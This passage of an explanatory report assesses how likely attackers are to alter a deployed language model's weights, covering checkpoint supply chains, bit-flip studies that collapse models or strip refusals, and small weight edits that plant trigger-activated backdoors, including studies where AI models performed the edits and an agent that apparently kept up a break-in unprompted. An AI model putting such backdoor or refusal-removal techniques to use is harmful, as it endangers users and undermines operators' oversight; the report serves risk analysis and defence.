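# How likely is it that an attacker alters a few parameters of a deployed language model?

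## What it means to tamper with a few parameters

A language model is a program that turns input text into output text through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. Training sets their values, which normally stay fixed afterward and together determine what the model outputs. Tampering with parameters means changing some of these stored numbers, so that people run a different model from the one its developer meant to release. Researchers have shown in the laboratory that very few changes can break a model or plant a chosen behaviour in it. But how likely this is to happen to a deployed model depends mostly on who can access its parameters.

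Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 that researchers have often used in weight-editing experiments, has 6,053,381,344. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion, of which about 104 billion are active at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The rest are inactive because the model is a "mixture of experts". The model card of its predecessor, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 expert blocks, of which the model uses 16 for each token (a word or piece of a word). A change inside one expert therefore has no effect until the model uses that expert to process a token.

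### How the numbers travel

A model's parameters are stored in several places before the model reaches users, and different people can change them in each. During training, the parameters are in the memory of a cluster of processors, and the training program periodically saves them to a checkpoint, the file or set of files that holds the whole model. The people who can change them at this stage are the developer's engineers with permissions on the cluster, the data centre's administrators and, less obviously, the maintainers of any software library that the training program loads.

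The format of a checkpoint matters for attacks that run code when the file is loaded, but hardly at all for attacks that only alter parameters. Older checkpoints use pickle, Python's general-purpose way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and the loading program carries them out, so a malicious file can run code on the machine that opens it. An early revision of EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b*, the public repository for GPT-J, stores the weights this way, and the site that hosts it shows a warning label listing the four Python components the file imports.

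Hugging Face designed a replacement, safetensors, to fix that vulnerability. According to Docs.rs' *safetensors* page, the file starts with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers, and the raw numbers follow. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page stresses that the file has no executable content. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would let such a file run arbitrary code. A third format, GGUF, dates from August 2023 and suits ordinary computers. According to The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* entry, it stores the weights, the metadata and the tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) in one file.

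None of this protects the values of the weights. A changed weight is still a number of the right type in the right place, so it loads normally. A safe weight format also doesn't cover other files distributed with the weights. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page offers safetensors files, but following its loading instructions also makes the user's machine trust code from the repository.

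A developer either keeps a finished checkpoint in private storage or uploads it to a model hub, a public site for downloading models, where it becomes a versioned folder. A later version of the folder for EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* is 72.6 gigabytes, with a history of 25 changes and seven contributors. It is that large because it holds several copies of the same model for different software, and changing one of those files would leave the others intact. Anyone with write permission on the folder can add a revision, as can anyone who steals that person's password or access token and, in principle, the hub's staff. In private storage, only some of the developer's employees, the cloud provider's administrators, and anyone who breaks in can change the checkpoint.

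Hugging Face also runs the largest hub, which is too big for anyone to inspect by hand. Huang (2026) reported more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, the announcement of the purchase. Users added about 2 million repositories (models, datasets and applications together) in the first ten months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the hub's autumn survey. Use is much more concentrated. Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring survey that the 200 most popular models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads.

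Many users load a quantized copy of a model, which someone has re-encoded at lower precision to save memory, instead of the developer's own file. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 at 4 bits from the start, but volunteers and small firms make most quantized copies. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news digest's summary of the hub's summer report, lists 28,531 GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the hub, of which Qwen itself had published 54. Constellation Research, quoting the same report, names Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, as the third-largest source of derivative models. Whoever makes a conversion can change any number in it, so the user has to trust that person as well as the developer.

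The file goes from the hub or private store to the disk of a server or laptop. The machine's administrators can change it there, as can the scripts that install new versions and any intruder who gains the same rights. The serving program then copies the weights into the memory of one or more GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic. Nobody has an ordinary reason to change the weights in memory after that, but the serving program could, and so could a hardware fault or an attack such as Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by rapidly and repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Reloading the file from disk undoes a change made only in memory, but not one made to the file itself.

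An attacker can also use an adapter to change a model's behaviour without altering the checkpoint its developer published. An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that a server loads on top of a model. *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, part of a list of security risks from the software-security non-profit OWASP, notes that popular serving programs let operators download adapters and apply them to a model already in service.

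### What "deployed" means, and what a hash can show

A closed model counts as deployed once its developer, or a host the developer has chosen, runs it and makes it available to users over a network. Thousands of copies may be in memory, but one organisation decides which checkpoint they are loaded from and can reload them all from a clean one.

An open-weight model is deployed as many separate copies. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows model releases, noted in late July that seven providers were already selling access to Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, each presumably running its own copy. Companies and individuals run an unknown number of other copies. An attacker who altered one provider's copy would reach that provider's customers. An attacker who altered the original on the hub would reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards, but not those who already had it. The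 developer could correct the file on the hub but could not recall copies already downloaded.

Hashes and signatures can tie a copy to its source. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash, so a user who knows the correct hash can recognise the correct file. But if the hash came from the download page, an attacker who controls that page may be able to replace both. A signature deals with this by proving that the holder of a particular key approved the hash. An attacker then needs the key or has to rely on users not checking the signature.

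OWASP says published models currently come with "no strong provenance assurances" and recommends signatures and file hashes to make up for that. Both work only on exact copies of files. Even an honestly made quantized copy has a different hash from the original, so the developer's signature cannot be used to verify it. The person who converted the model can sign the result, but that proves only who made it, not that the conversion was faithful. Checking the file at loading time also doesn't detect later changes in GPU memory.

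### Three measures of a small change

Papers on tampering with "a few parameters" measure the size of the change in at least three ways. They may count the bits flipped, the individual parameters changed, or the numbers needed to describe the change. These counts can differ by factors of thousands or more for the same change.

A single bit flip is small by all of these measures. It changes one binary digit of one parameter, which can shift the parameter's value slightly or by many orders of magnitude, depending on the digit. The bit's location is enough to describe the flip. A 4-bit copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro holds about 11 trillion bits, so 44 binary digits are enough to identify any one of them.

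Weight edits are different. The best-known method comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which treats one matrix in one layer of the model as a memory that stores associations. A key goes in, which is a list of numbers that stands for a subject such as a person or a building, and a value comes out, a list that carries what the model associates with that subject. To change the association, the method adds a correction to the matrix W:

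new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Here k is the key for the chosen subject, v is the output the editor wants for k, and C is a fixed matrix that records how keys typically vary, which the paper's method estimates from a sample of Wikipedia text. When the new matrix is multiplied by k, the first term gives the old output, Wk, and the second gives v − Wk, because the denominator of Λ cancels, so the sum is v. Including C keeps the disturbance to the memory's other associations as small as possible, in the least-squares sense.

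The correction is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column of numbers, Λ, and one row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Such a product generally has a non-zero number in every position, so in GPT-J, where the matrix is 16,384 by 4,096, the edit changes 67,108,864 entries, about 1.1% of the whole model. But the column and row together contain only 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers, roughly three millionths of the number of parameters in the model, and anyone who has the original model and those 20,480 numbers can reproduce the edit in full.

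| Change to GPT-J, stored at 16 bits | Bits flipped | Entries changed | Numbers that describe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bit flip | 1 | 1 | 2 (which entry, which digit) |
| Rank-one edit of one matrix | up to about 1.07 billion | about 67 million | 20,480 |
| Rank-16 adapter on the same matrix | up to about 1.07 billion, once merged | about 67 million | 327,680 |
| Full retraining | up to about 97 billion | about 6.05 billion | about 6.05 billion |

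The bit counts for the edits are upper bounds, because a slightly changed number keeps most of its digits and rounding leaves some entries unchanged. The table includes the adapter because the common kind, LoRA, has the same construction as a rank-one edit, with more columns and rows. A rank-one edit could be distributed as a very small adapter.

Someone who has permission to change one parameter in a checkpoint file almost always has permission to change them all, or to swap in a different model. Such an attacker could also retrain the model on poisoned examples, given enough computing power, so they would choose a small edit for convenience or some other advantage.

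The main advantage of altering only a few parameters is concealment. An edit that leaves nearly all of the model's other behaviour unchanged is more likely to pass the tests that a buyer or host runs before deploying the model. This helps only against checks of behaviour, because a hash comparison detects a one-bit change as easily as a complete replacement.

In the other case, the attacker targets the weights in memory and cannot change more than a few of them. The attacker has no permission to write to the weights and instead flips bits through a hardware flaw. This produces only a few flips, in places the attacker only partly controls, so it matters a great deal whether a few flips can achieve anything useful to the attacker.

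### Four steps that must all succeed

For tampering to do what an attacker wants, four things have to happen:

1. The attacker gets write access to a checkpoint, or to a copy of it in memory, that someone else will run.
2. The altered copy goes into service and people use it.
3. The change has the intended effect on the model's output.
4. Nobody notices and removes it before it has had that effect.

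The probability that all four steps happen is the product of each step's probability given the steps before it. The steps are not independent. A staff member who can alter the production checkpoint can probably also get it served, and may know which tests it has to pass. A stranger with a new account on a model hub has neither advantage.

Most laboratory studies measure the third factor. Experimenters load a model on their own machine, change it, and record how often the planted behaviour appears. Suppose, using invented figures, that it appears 95% of the time, and that an altered copy reaches users half the time and escapes notice half the time. If the chance of getting write access is 1 in 10, the whole attack succeeds about once in 42 attempts. If it is 1 in 1,000, the attack succeeds about once in 4,200. The experiment is identical in both cases because the experimenters start with write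 access. Even a 100% success rate would not show how hard that access is for an attacker to get.

The hard step also differs between the two routes, so an average over them would describe neither. Anyone can easily publish an altered model under a name that resembles a famous one, but getting people to download it is hard. According to The AI Wire, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Taking over the account behind one of the 200 most popular models is difficult, but an attacker who succeeds doesn't need to attract downloads because people already download those models.

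The likelihood also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 4,200 chance of success, a thousand independent attempts would give about a one in five chance that at least one succeeds. With 3 million public models, attackers are always more likely to alter some model somewhere than the model a particular hospital uses.

Existing risk ratings blur these distinctions. *Model Manipulation*, an entry in RAND's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, rates the difficulty "moderate" and the consequences "high". It explains that the attacker needs some knowledge of how developers build and release models, and that open repositories with weak controls on provenance have made the attack easier. These ratings are reasonable for the category as a whole, but the category covers altering, replacing and stealing models by any route. The difficulty rating also doesn't measure how often anyone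 attempts an attack, which depends on who wants to.

### Who would do it

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) sorts attackers by the access they have. Ordinary users can only send prompts, so they cannot alter parameters. The remaining groups are people who supply adapters or model updates, people who can tamper with files in the supply chain, and insiders or operators with privileged access to model versions and deployment settings. Attackers with the same access may have different motives, and motive affects which of the four steps an attacker will put effort into.

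Criminals want money, and usually want it soon. An altered model could recommend one company's products over another's. It could also steer customers to a fraudulent site, and OWASP describes a scenario of this kind, in which an attacker repackages a mobile app with a tampered model. But a criminal who can plant a file on someone's machine could plant malicious code instead, which can steal passwords right away and requires no knowledge of neural networks.

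Insiders have already completed the first step. They may want to sabotage the model, act on a grudge, earn outside payment, or add a hidden behaviour that serves their own views. Their obstacles are the internal controls that Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list as defences, such as audit logs, approval workflows and a division of duties that keeps any one person from acting alone.

States can be more patient than criminals and have more ways to gain access. An intelligence service can recruit an insider, break into a supplier, or pressure a developer or host under its jurisdiction, which may make a break-in unnecessary. It might want a model that writes insecure code for particular targets, slants its answers on particular subjects, or fails at a chosen moment. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. It suits all of these goals better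 than a crude change that shows up in every conversation, but it also has to stay hidden for longer, perhaps for years, which makes the fourth step harder.

Automated agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools, are the newest group. When an agent acts on a person's instructions, the goal is that person's, and the agent mainly makes attempts easier and more numerous. Agents may also act without being told to. Hugging Face's summer report, as The AI Wire summarises it, describes an agent that kept up a break-in at Hugging Face for some time without anyone having told it to, which the company believes had not happened before.

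## Experiments on flipping single bits in a model's weights

A hardware attack flips only a few bits, and most flips have almost no effect on the model. But researchers have found single bits that, when flipped, leave a model unable to answer simple questions. They have also removed a model's refusals, or changed its answer to a particular question, by flipping a small set of bits.

### What one flip does to a number

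Many models store each parameter in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the whole number E and the fraction bits spell F, the stored value is:

± 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128)

For 0.5, E is 126 and F is 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit raises F to 1 and changes the value to 0.5039. Flipping the top exponent bit raises E to 254 and changes the value to 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. In float16, another 16-bit format with fewer exponent bits, the same flip turns 0.5 into 32,768.

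Quantized copies often use 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of this format. The software sets a step size for each block of weights so that the largest weight is 127 steps from zero, and rounds every other weight to a whole number of steps. Flipping the lowest bit moves a weight by one step, and flipping the top bit moves it by 128. If the largest weight in the block is 1, the software stores 0.5 as 64 steps, and flipping the top bit changes that to −64, or about −0.504. A flip in this format therefore can't move a weight by much more than the size of the largest weight in its block.

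### Why a few bits matter so much

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, simulated random bit flips in an 8-bit copy of OPT-125M, a small model with 125 million parameters. They ran 500 trials with 3 errors per 10,000 bits, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. They counted a trial as a failure if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, rose above 100. Only 26 trials failed, but when Liu and Chen traced some of the failures, they found single flips that could reproduce the collapse on their own.

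A model multiplies each weight by an incoming number, called an activation, so any error in the weight is multiplied by that activation too. Most activations near the fault were between −0.2 and 0.2, but the damaging flips were all in weights applied to one channel, where activations reached about 6. The same weight error therefore did at least 30 times as much damage there.

An attacker can't test every bit to find the harmful ones, because a model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters has 128 billion bits. Researchers use gradients to choose which bits to test. A parameter's gradient is the rate at which the model's error changes as that parameter changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the change a flip would make to the parameter gives an estimate of how much the flip would change the error. This estimate is rough because a flip often changes the parameter by a large amount, so researchers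 then flip the most promising bits in their own copy of the model and measure the effect.

This search is cheap enough for a criminal group or a state. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) found a critical bit in a model with 14 billion parameters in about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU. Finding a set of bits takes longer, because each flip changes which others are useful. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) took about nine days on one GPU to find 25 bits in a model with 7 billion parameters.

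### Collapse

Breaking the model is the easiest thing to do with a bit flip. Guo and colleagues tried to do this with one flip while keeping the altered weight within the normal range for its layer, so that a scan for abnormal values would not detect it. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before the attack, the bfloat16 versions scored between 53% and 77% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and between 83% and 96% on SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative. After one flip, every model scored 0% on both.

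Guessing would score 25% on MMLU and 50% on SST-2, so a score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving recognisable answers at all. The altered weight is hard to spot, but *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, says that users would easily notice such output.

These are also best-case results for the attacker. Guo and colleagues reported the best of three runs and measured accuracy on 100 questions. Still, depending on the model and the test, 7 to 62 of the 100 top-ranked candidate bits in the bfloat16 models were each enough to push accuracy below chance. When the researchers excluded the part of Llama 3.1 8B that held most of these bits from their search, they found 18 more elsewhere.

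Other search methods do less well with a single flip. Wang and colleagues took the 64 top-ranked bits from each of five methods, not including SBFA, and flipped them one at a time in three models. With the most damaging method, 62 of the 64 flips at least halved the MMLU accuracy of Mistral-7B, but none cut the accuracy of Gemma-2-2B by as much as a tenth. On Llama-2-7B, 63 of the 64 cut accuracy by between a tenth and a half. Those losses are serious because the model started at 47%, so losing half would put it slightly below guessing.

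In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) made models collapse without using gradients, by looking for layers and weights with unusually large activations. They tested six models at 8 or 4 bits per parameter, and needed between 1 and 24 flips to reduce each to roughly the level of guessing. When Wang and colleagues flipped bits chosen by this method one at a time, at most one of the 64 flips halved a model's accuracy. They used a different quantization scheme, so this isn't an exact replication, but it suggests that an attacker using the method would usually need several flips.

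*Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, October 2025) is weak evidence that flipping one bit can turn a working model malicious. The paper reports that a single flip in a GGUF file could make DeepSeek and Qwen models state falsehoods, reason poorly or produce harmful content, depending on the bit. But the results don't show three distinct behaviours. The flips credited with harmful content also cut average accuracy to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. This looks like a collapse in which some of the output happens to be harmful. It is also unclear how many bits they flipped, because their description of the set-up mentions units of 500 flips.

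Bit flips can make a model's answers wrong while its text stays fluent. In *SilentStriker*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for such flips by penalising both correct answers and unnatural text. They tested five models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using 50 flips for 8-bit copies and 100 for 4-bit copies. The 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 65.7% to 7.6% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, while its score for natural language fell only from 66.0 to 63.0 out of 100.

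That naturalness score overstates how natural the attacked model's output is. The language model that assigned it was instructed to be very lenient and to allow 60 to 80 points even for text that might be meaningless. The attacked model's perplexity roughly tripled. In one published example, it confidently names Mauna Kea as the world's tallest mountain, which could pass for an ordinary mistake. But when asked for the boiling point of water, it replies that it is looking for a simple answer of around three numbers. A user might tolerate such answers for a while, but an operator who ran even a short test with known answers would see that something was badly wrong.

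### Loss of refusals

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. In December 2024, before the other attacks described here, Coalson and colleagues showed that flipping a few bits can undo much of this training. They flipped 5 to 25 bits in each of ten open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. On a standard set of 159 harmful requests, the average share that drew a harmful response rose from 9% to 90%. Accuracy on ordinary tests fell by only 2.3 percentage points on average. For comparison, they also ran an existing method of removing refusals, which changed an average of 4.6 billion parameters per model and raised the share to 80%.

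This change is much harder to notice than a collapse. An operator who checks only general ability would probably miss a drop of two points. But a few dozen harmful test requests would reveal the change, because the model has lost its refusals for everyone, not just the attacker.

Someone who wants an open-weight model without refusals can download it and alter their own copy without attacking a server. Flipping bits in someone else's copy makes more sense for an attacker who wants to embarrass the operator or harm its users.

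### A chosen answer

A patient attacker would more likely want to make a model give a particular false answer while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. Guo and colleagues tried this in the TFL experiments on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for flips that would make a model give false answers of their choosing both when asked who the first president of the United States was and when asked what the highest mountain is.

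The number of flips depended on the model, and less plausible false answers took more. Qwen3-8B needed three or four flips to name William Henry Harrison and Mount Chimborazo, and Llama 3.1 8B needed 13 or 14 for a similar pair. The researchers had picked these answers partly because the model already gave their opening words a fairly high probability. Making Qwen3-8B answer "Sakiko" and "Mount Anon", which have nothing to do with the questions, took 32 flips.

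The side effects were larger than the paper's emphasis on precision suggests. Its main results don't include scores for the unmodified models, but Xu and colleagues had tested the same ones. With 8-bit weights, Llama 3.1 8B scored 74.8% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, before any attack, and 36% after the TFL flips. Qwen3-8B fell from 70.9% to 48%. The comparison is rough because the two papers' set-ups probably differ, since some of Qwen3-8B's other scores were higher after the attack than before it. Even so, changing two facts seems to have made these models much worse at recalling others.

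Almalky and colleagues also describe one of their results as targeted. With 2 to 10 bit flips, they made three models choose option C on at least 90% of the multiple-choice questions they measured. The attacker can choose the output this way, but not which questions receive it. A model that answers C to nearly everything is broken, and anyone who reads ten of its answers will see the pattern.

| Outcome | Flips needed | What an operator could notice |
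|---|---|---|
| Obvious collapse (Guo and colleagues, SBFA; Almalky and colleagues) | 1 to 24 | Nonsense or repeated answers within a few prompts |
| Fluent but wrong (Xu and colleagues) | 50 at 8 bits, 100 at 4 bits | Very low scores on any test with known answers |
| Loss of refusals (Coalson and colleagues) | 5 to 25 | Little on ordinary tests, a great deal on harmful requests |
| Chosen answers to two questions (Guo and colleagues, TFL) | 3 to 14 if plausible, 32 if not | Weaker factual recall, or the false answers if someone asks |

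The finding that one flip can be enough therefore applies mainly to making a model collapse, which is the easiest outcome to detect and the least useful to most attackers.

### What carries over to a deployed model

Most of these results come from flips made in software. Coalson and colleagues assumed in their ten-model experiment that an attacker could flip any bit, and Wang and colleagues excluded physical flips from their work. Three of the papers also include tests on real memory, but whether an attacker can flip the required bit in hardware is a separate question from what the flip would do.

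An attacker also has to know which bits to flip, and most of the searches for them use the target's exact weights. If a company serves an open-weight model unchanged, the attacker can download those weights. For a closed model, only insiders and people who have stolen the weights can run these searches. If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private, the attacker can download a similar model but not the exact weights.

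Almalky and colleagues argue that a public model with the same architecture is enough for an attacker to find which bits to flip. They show only that the same bits cause a collapse whichever dataset the attacker uses to find them and whichever one the victim uses afterwards. This doesn't establish that flipping those bits would also cause a collapse in a model with different weights.

Coalson and colleagues tested whether bit flips transfer between models by finding bits to flip in one model and flipping the same positions in another. When the two models differed only in the last stage of their training, the flips drew harmful responses to 70% of the requests, compared with 87% for flips found on the target itself. The rate was 49% when the models shared their original training but not their fine-tuning, and below 20% when their original training or size differed.

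Bit flips that make a model collapse can carry over to fine-tuned versions better than flips that remove its refusals. Wang and colleagues found damaging bits in language models, then flipped the same positions in image-reading models that other developers had built from those language models with further training. In the models built on Llama-2-7B, all 64 flips from the most damaging method at least halved accuracy on questions about images. So fine-tuning a public model in private gives little protection against an attack that only aims to break the model, and only partial protection against one that removes its refusals.

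Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model from well-chosen flips. With 18 flips, Coalson and colleagues got Llama 3 70B, the largest model they attacked, to give harmful responses to 98% of the requests. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has 40 times as many parameters and is a mixture of experts, whereas Llama 3 70B is "dense", meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Xu and colleagues, who tested only dense models, point out that a server short of memory may repeatedly load and unload experts. An attacker would then struggle to find the right weight and keep it corrupted.

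That helps less with the parts of the model that handle every token, such as the router, which selects the experts to use. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) targets these routers to try to trap the model in endless output. The largest current models may be vulnerable too, but the flip counts from dense models with 8 billion parameters can't be applied to them directly.

Quantized copies are somewhat harder to break. Guo and colleagues succeeded with a single flip in 11 of 14 tests when they could change only the 8-bit integers. Gemma 3 12B needed the most flips, five on one test and seven on the other. However, quantization software usually leaves some small blocks of parameters at 16 bits. When the researchers could flip bits there too, one flip was enough in every test. Liu and Chen mention another weak point, the scale factors that convert the stored integers back into weights. Each scale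 factor applies to a group of weights, so corrupting one changes the whole group.

Quantization also makes an attacker's preparation harder to reuse. The exponent bits that Coalson and colleagues flipped don't exist in an integer copy of a model. Xu and colleagues found that flipping the top bit worked well at 8 bits but had no noticeable effect on a 4-bit copy, even after 500 flips, so they had to choose bits differently. Tens of thousands of conversions of popular models are in circulation, so an attacker would first need to find out which one the target is running.

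### Accidental flips

Bits also flip without an attacker. Liu and Chen mention cosmic radiation and running chips at too low a voltage as causes. Accidental flips can have the same effect as some of the attacks above, but not others.

In bfloat16, one in 16 random flips hits the top exponent bit. This turns a typical small weight into a number so large that it may well disrupt everything calculated from it. When Guo and colleagues let their search choose flips without limiting the size of the change, the first flip on all three models caused a numerical error that stopped the run. Most other random flips change a weight slightly and have no visible effect, so accidental flips tend to be either harmless or obvious.

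A random bit flip is unlikely to make a model give a specific answer that an attacker would choose. Qwen3-8B has about 130 billion bits in bfloat16, so a random flip has a 1 in 130 billion chance of hitting any particular one. Many bits may make the model name the wrong president when flipped, but a random flip is no more likely to hit those than any others. Removing refusals by accident is even less likely, because it takes at least five well-chosen flips. If an operator found either change in a model's weights, a memory fault would be a poor explanation.

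The experiment with OPT-125M is a stress test and doesn't show how often accidents break models in practice. At the error rate Liu and Chen simulated, a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory would hold about 190 million wrong bits at once. A fair comparison with deliberate flips would need the measured error rate of a particular fleet after ECC has repaired what it can. An operator whose model suddenly produces nonsense can start by reloading the weights. If the failure keeps coming back, the likely causes include a defective memory chip, a damaged file and an attacker who still has access.

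## Experiments on small edits that plant a chosen behaviour

An attacker who can rewrite a checkpoint, unlike one who flips bits in memory, can set any parameter to any value and test the result before anyone else runs it. Researchers have planted backdoors this way by changing a few thousand parameters. In November 2026, several groups reported assigning this task to commercial AI models, one of which completed it in about 15 minutes for under two dollars.

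### How an edit changes one association

Many of these edits treat a matrix as a store of keys and values, as in the GPT-J example above. The matrix here is much smaller than one in a real model, but the arithmetic is the same.

```
 old W        correction       new W
[ 2  1 ]     [  1   1 ]      [  3  2 ]
[ 0  3 ]  +  [ -1  -1 ]   =  [ -1  2 ]
```

The key (1, 1) retrieves (3, 3), because 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 and 0 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 3. Suppose an attacker wants it to retrieve (5, 1) instead, a change of (2, −2). The correction to the weight matrix is the column (2, −2) multiplied by the row (½, ½). Multiplying that row by the key gives 1, so the retrieved value changes by (2, −2).

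| Key | Relation to the chosen key | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | The chosen key | (3, 3) | (5, 1) |
| (1, −1) | At right angles | (1, −3) | (1, −3) |
| (1, 0) | Partly overlapping | (2, 0) | (3, −1) |

For the key at right angles, the row gives ½ − ½ = 0, so nothing changes. The overlapping key receives half of the correction, even if the attacker doesn't want it to. The side effects of an edit therefore depend on how closely other keys resemble the chosen one. Real keys contain thousands of numbers, so they have far more room to be nearly at right angles to each other. The edit is a backdoor if the attacker finds a row that gives 1 for a trigger and almost 0 for everything else the model normally reads.

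This correction changed all four entries of the matrix to alter one association. An attacker can change far fewer entries by rewriting single neurons. Each neuron in these layers computes one number from the incoming activations, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the model's running state. If the computed number stays near zero except when the trigger appears, the neuron does the same job as the rank-one correction.

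### Backdoors in current models

The most worrying recent result concerns agents that run commands on a computer. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft looked for dormant neurons, which can be switched off with almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions. They rewrote one such neuron for each token of the command they wanted the model to issue. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model built for command-line work, they rewrote seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer. If each neuron has three lists of 4,096 weights, as is usual at this size, the edit changed about 86,000 parameters, or 0.001% of the model.

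The edit was fitted on only 23 recorded sessions, seven with the trigger and 16 without. The trigger was an ordinary phrase that could turn up in a file or a tool's output, and the planted command only printed a harmless marker. The edited model predicted that command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the trigger and in none of the more than 2,000 that didn't.

These figures come from checking the model's predictions against recorded sessions, so they don't measure how often a freely acting agent would have run the command. The attack also works less well when the attacker doesn't know which agent program runs the model. Each program expects commands in its own format, and a command in the wrong format does nothing. Zeng and colleagues trained one edit of Qwen3.6-27B to adapt its command to the program. The edited model produced the right text in 75% of triggered sessions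 for one program, 26% for another, and 40% for a third that was not used in training.

Ordinary tests would probably not have exposed the edits. The unmodified Qwen3.6-27B solved 61.7% of the problems on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 88 command-line tasks, the original completed 41 and each edited version completed 37. Each model tried each task only once, so a gap of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

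Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, tested whether an attacker needs to understand how such edits work. They gave DeepSeek's Flash model a written description of a backdoor, a few hundred labelled reviews, and tools for examining and editing another model's weights. The backdoor was meant to make the edited model call a positive review negative when a lone "§" followed the word "Sentiment:". Flash had to work out where and how to change the weights.

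The attack succeeded in all 18 sessions, on three models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. On average, the trigger flipped the models' classification of 99.2% of positive reviews of the kind used for editing and 97.6% of those from a different website. A session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. The average score on seven multiple-choice tests rose by 0.07 percentage points. The score on school arithmetic fell by 1.7 points, mostly because one model stopped formatting its answers correctly and another got slightly worse.

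In 17 of the sessions, the editor arrived at a rank-one correction like the one above. One of these corrections changed 22.47 million of the 22.54 million entries in a matrix, each by very little. In the one remaining session, the editor rewrote a single neuron of Llama 3.2 1B, changing 6,144 parameters, or 0.0005% of the model. That edit worked on at least 99.8% of triggered reviews with almost no side effects, but it happened only once, so it isn't clear how reliably an AI editor could repeat it.

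Limiting the effect to the exact trigger took more work than getting the trigger to work. In the worst case for each model, the editor's first attempts also made the model misclassify an extra 25% to 55% of reviews with similar symbols, such as "§§". Several rounds of testing and correction reduced that figure to under 4% on the kind of review used for editing. It was still about 10% when an edit made with short restaurant and shop reviews was tested on longer film reviews.

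AI editors seem to do much better when they can test their edits. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) let its editors read the target model's weights and write new ones, but not run the model. Of five editors, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra backdoored Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that the researchers had trained to sort news articles. DeepSeek's Flash model, which succeeded every time for Liu and colleagues, got the trigger to work on 3.5% of articles. The two studies also used different tasks and target models, which may explain some of the difference. An attacker who has the model file can run it as often as they like, so the experiments that allowed testing are closer to a real attack.

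A planted behaviour can also be useful to a criminal when the edited model isn't an agent and has no command line. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, had two of Anthropic's Claude models edit systems that screen images for harmful content. Adding a trigger pattern too faint for people to see made the edited systems pass 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have blocked. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. The smallest edit changed 0.0003% of the weights, and attacking each system cost less than $30. One Claude model's own safety filter stopped it partway through one job, but the other model completed that job.

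Results are less consistent when researchers try one method on many models. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried to make 18 models output a short marker after a trigger, using gradients to choose which weights to change. Eight produced it with the initial settings, two more did after larger changes, and another did with a different trigger. Some of the remaining attempts were incomplete. The best edit changed about 0.0002% of the 2.8 billion parameters in Phi-2, took under six minutes, and barely affected the model's predictions on eight ordinary prompts. But the edit to Phi-4-mini broke the model, raising its perplexity on those prompts from 33 to nearly 11,000.

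### A useful repair with a hidden addition

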